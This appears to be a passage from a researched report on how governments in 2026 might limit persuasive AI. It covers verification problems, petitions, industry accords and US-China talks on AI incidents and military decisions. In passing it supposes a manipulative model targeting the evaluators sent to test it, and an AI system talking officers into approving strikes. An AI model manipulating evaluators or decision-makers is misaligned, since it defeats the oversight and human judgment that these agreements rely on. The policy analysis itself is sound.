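Governments would like to protect their own citizens from persuasion by foreign chatbots, but some would also like to use chatbots to persuade foreigners. A country that gave up persuasive AI could not easily tell whether its rivals had done the same, because they could run their campaigns covertly. Inspectors can count the chips in a large data centre, but they would have much more trouble finding a small team training a reward model on a few rented machines.

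A halt on large training runs alone would be the easiest for governments to agree on, because their intelligence services could keep their existing models and go on improving them. But it would also do the least to limit persuasion capability.

Fear of losing ground makes any halt harder. Minyang Jiang, an executive at the lender Credibly, told PYMNTS that pulling back would help whoever kept going. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, former American national security official Chris McGuire said that the limited September 2026 agreement between the United States and China might already be close to the most their relationship allows.

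### Persuasion in the proposals of 2026

Campaigns for slower AI development in 2026 have mostly been about dangers other than persuasion and manipulation. That summer, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue* reports that they wanted "technical and governance tools" that could give people time to deal with new risks. In Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*, a signatory from OpenAI cited progress in software engineering, mathematics and science as his reason for supporting the petition. PYMNTS concluded that the threat had moved from AI's statements to its actions.

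The White House accord that AI companies signed in September was similarly general. According to thezvi's *AI #188*, it allowed the companies to meet and agree on safety standards, and called for evaluators to work inside the companies. His account does not single out persuasion. The evaluators could still test for it, and probably should, because a manipulative model would have good reason to target them first.

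thezvi's *AI #196* reported that OpenAI proposed in late November using perplexity to pace development. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. OpenAI would use the figure from a model's initial training, which makes it a convenient measure of general progress but would make it a bad measure of persuasion. The two versions of GPT-4o probably had much the same initial training, so their perplexity would have been about equal, although one was 3.5 points more persuasive.

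The talks between the United States and China have also focused on accidents and attacks. At a summit in September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had named uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups among the risks under discussion, according to the news site Arab48. The White House did not define which incidents the channel would cover. Specialists who spoke to VOA suggested an AI agent that broke into computer systems, an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital, or an incident that affected nuclear command. They did not mention a campaign to manipulate voters. An incident channel would be poorly suited to reporting such a campaign, which might run for months before anyone noticed it and might be the work of the other government.

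Officials went further in November, though not on persuasion. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the aims of the next talks as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgment in control, and alerting each other to serious incidents. At a summit in Shenzhen that month, Interfax-Ukraine reported, Trump said he opposed any global regulation that could control or hold back AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described China's president, Xi Jinping, as more cooperative. A day or so later, Trump said he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had said what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

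The closest the two governments have come to the subject is an agreement between their presidents, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This protects people only if the humans involved make up their own minds. Anthropic's experiment with professional analysts suggests that they might not, since the analysts usually chose whichever option the AI agent argued for. An officer who approves a strike after reading an AI system's assessment would satisfy the agreement, even if the system had talked him into it. American and Chinese negotiators could start by testing how often officers in a war game change a decision when an AI argues for one option, which would not require either government to stop training a model.
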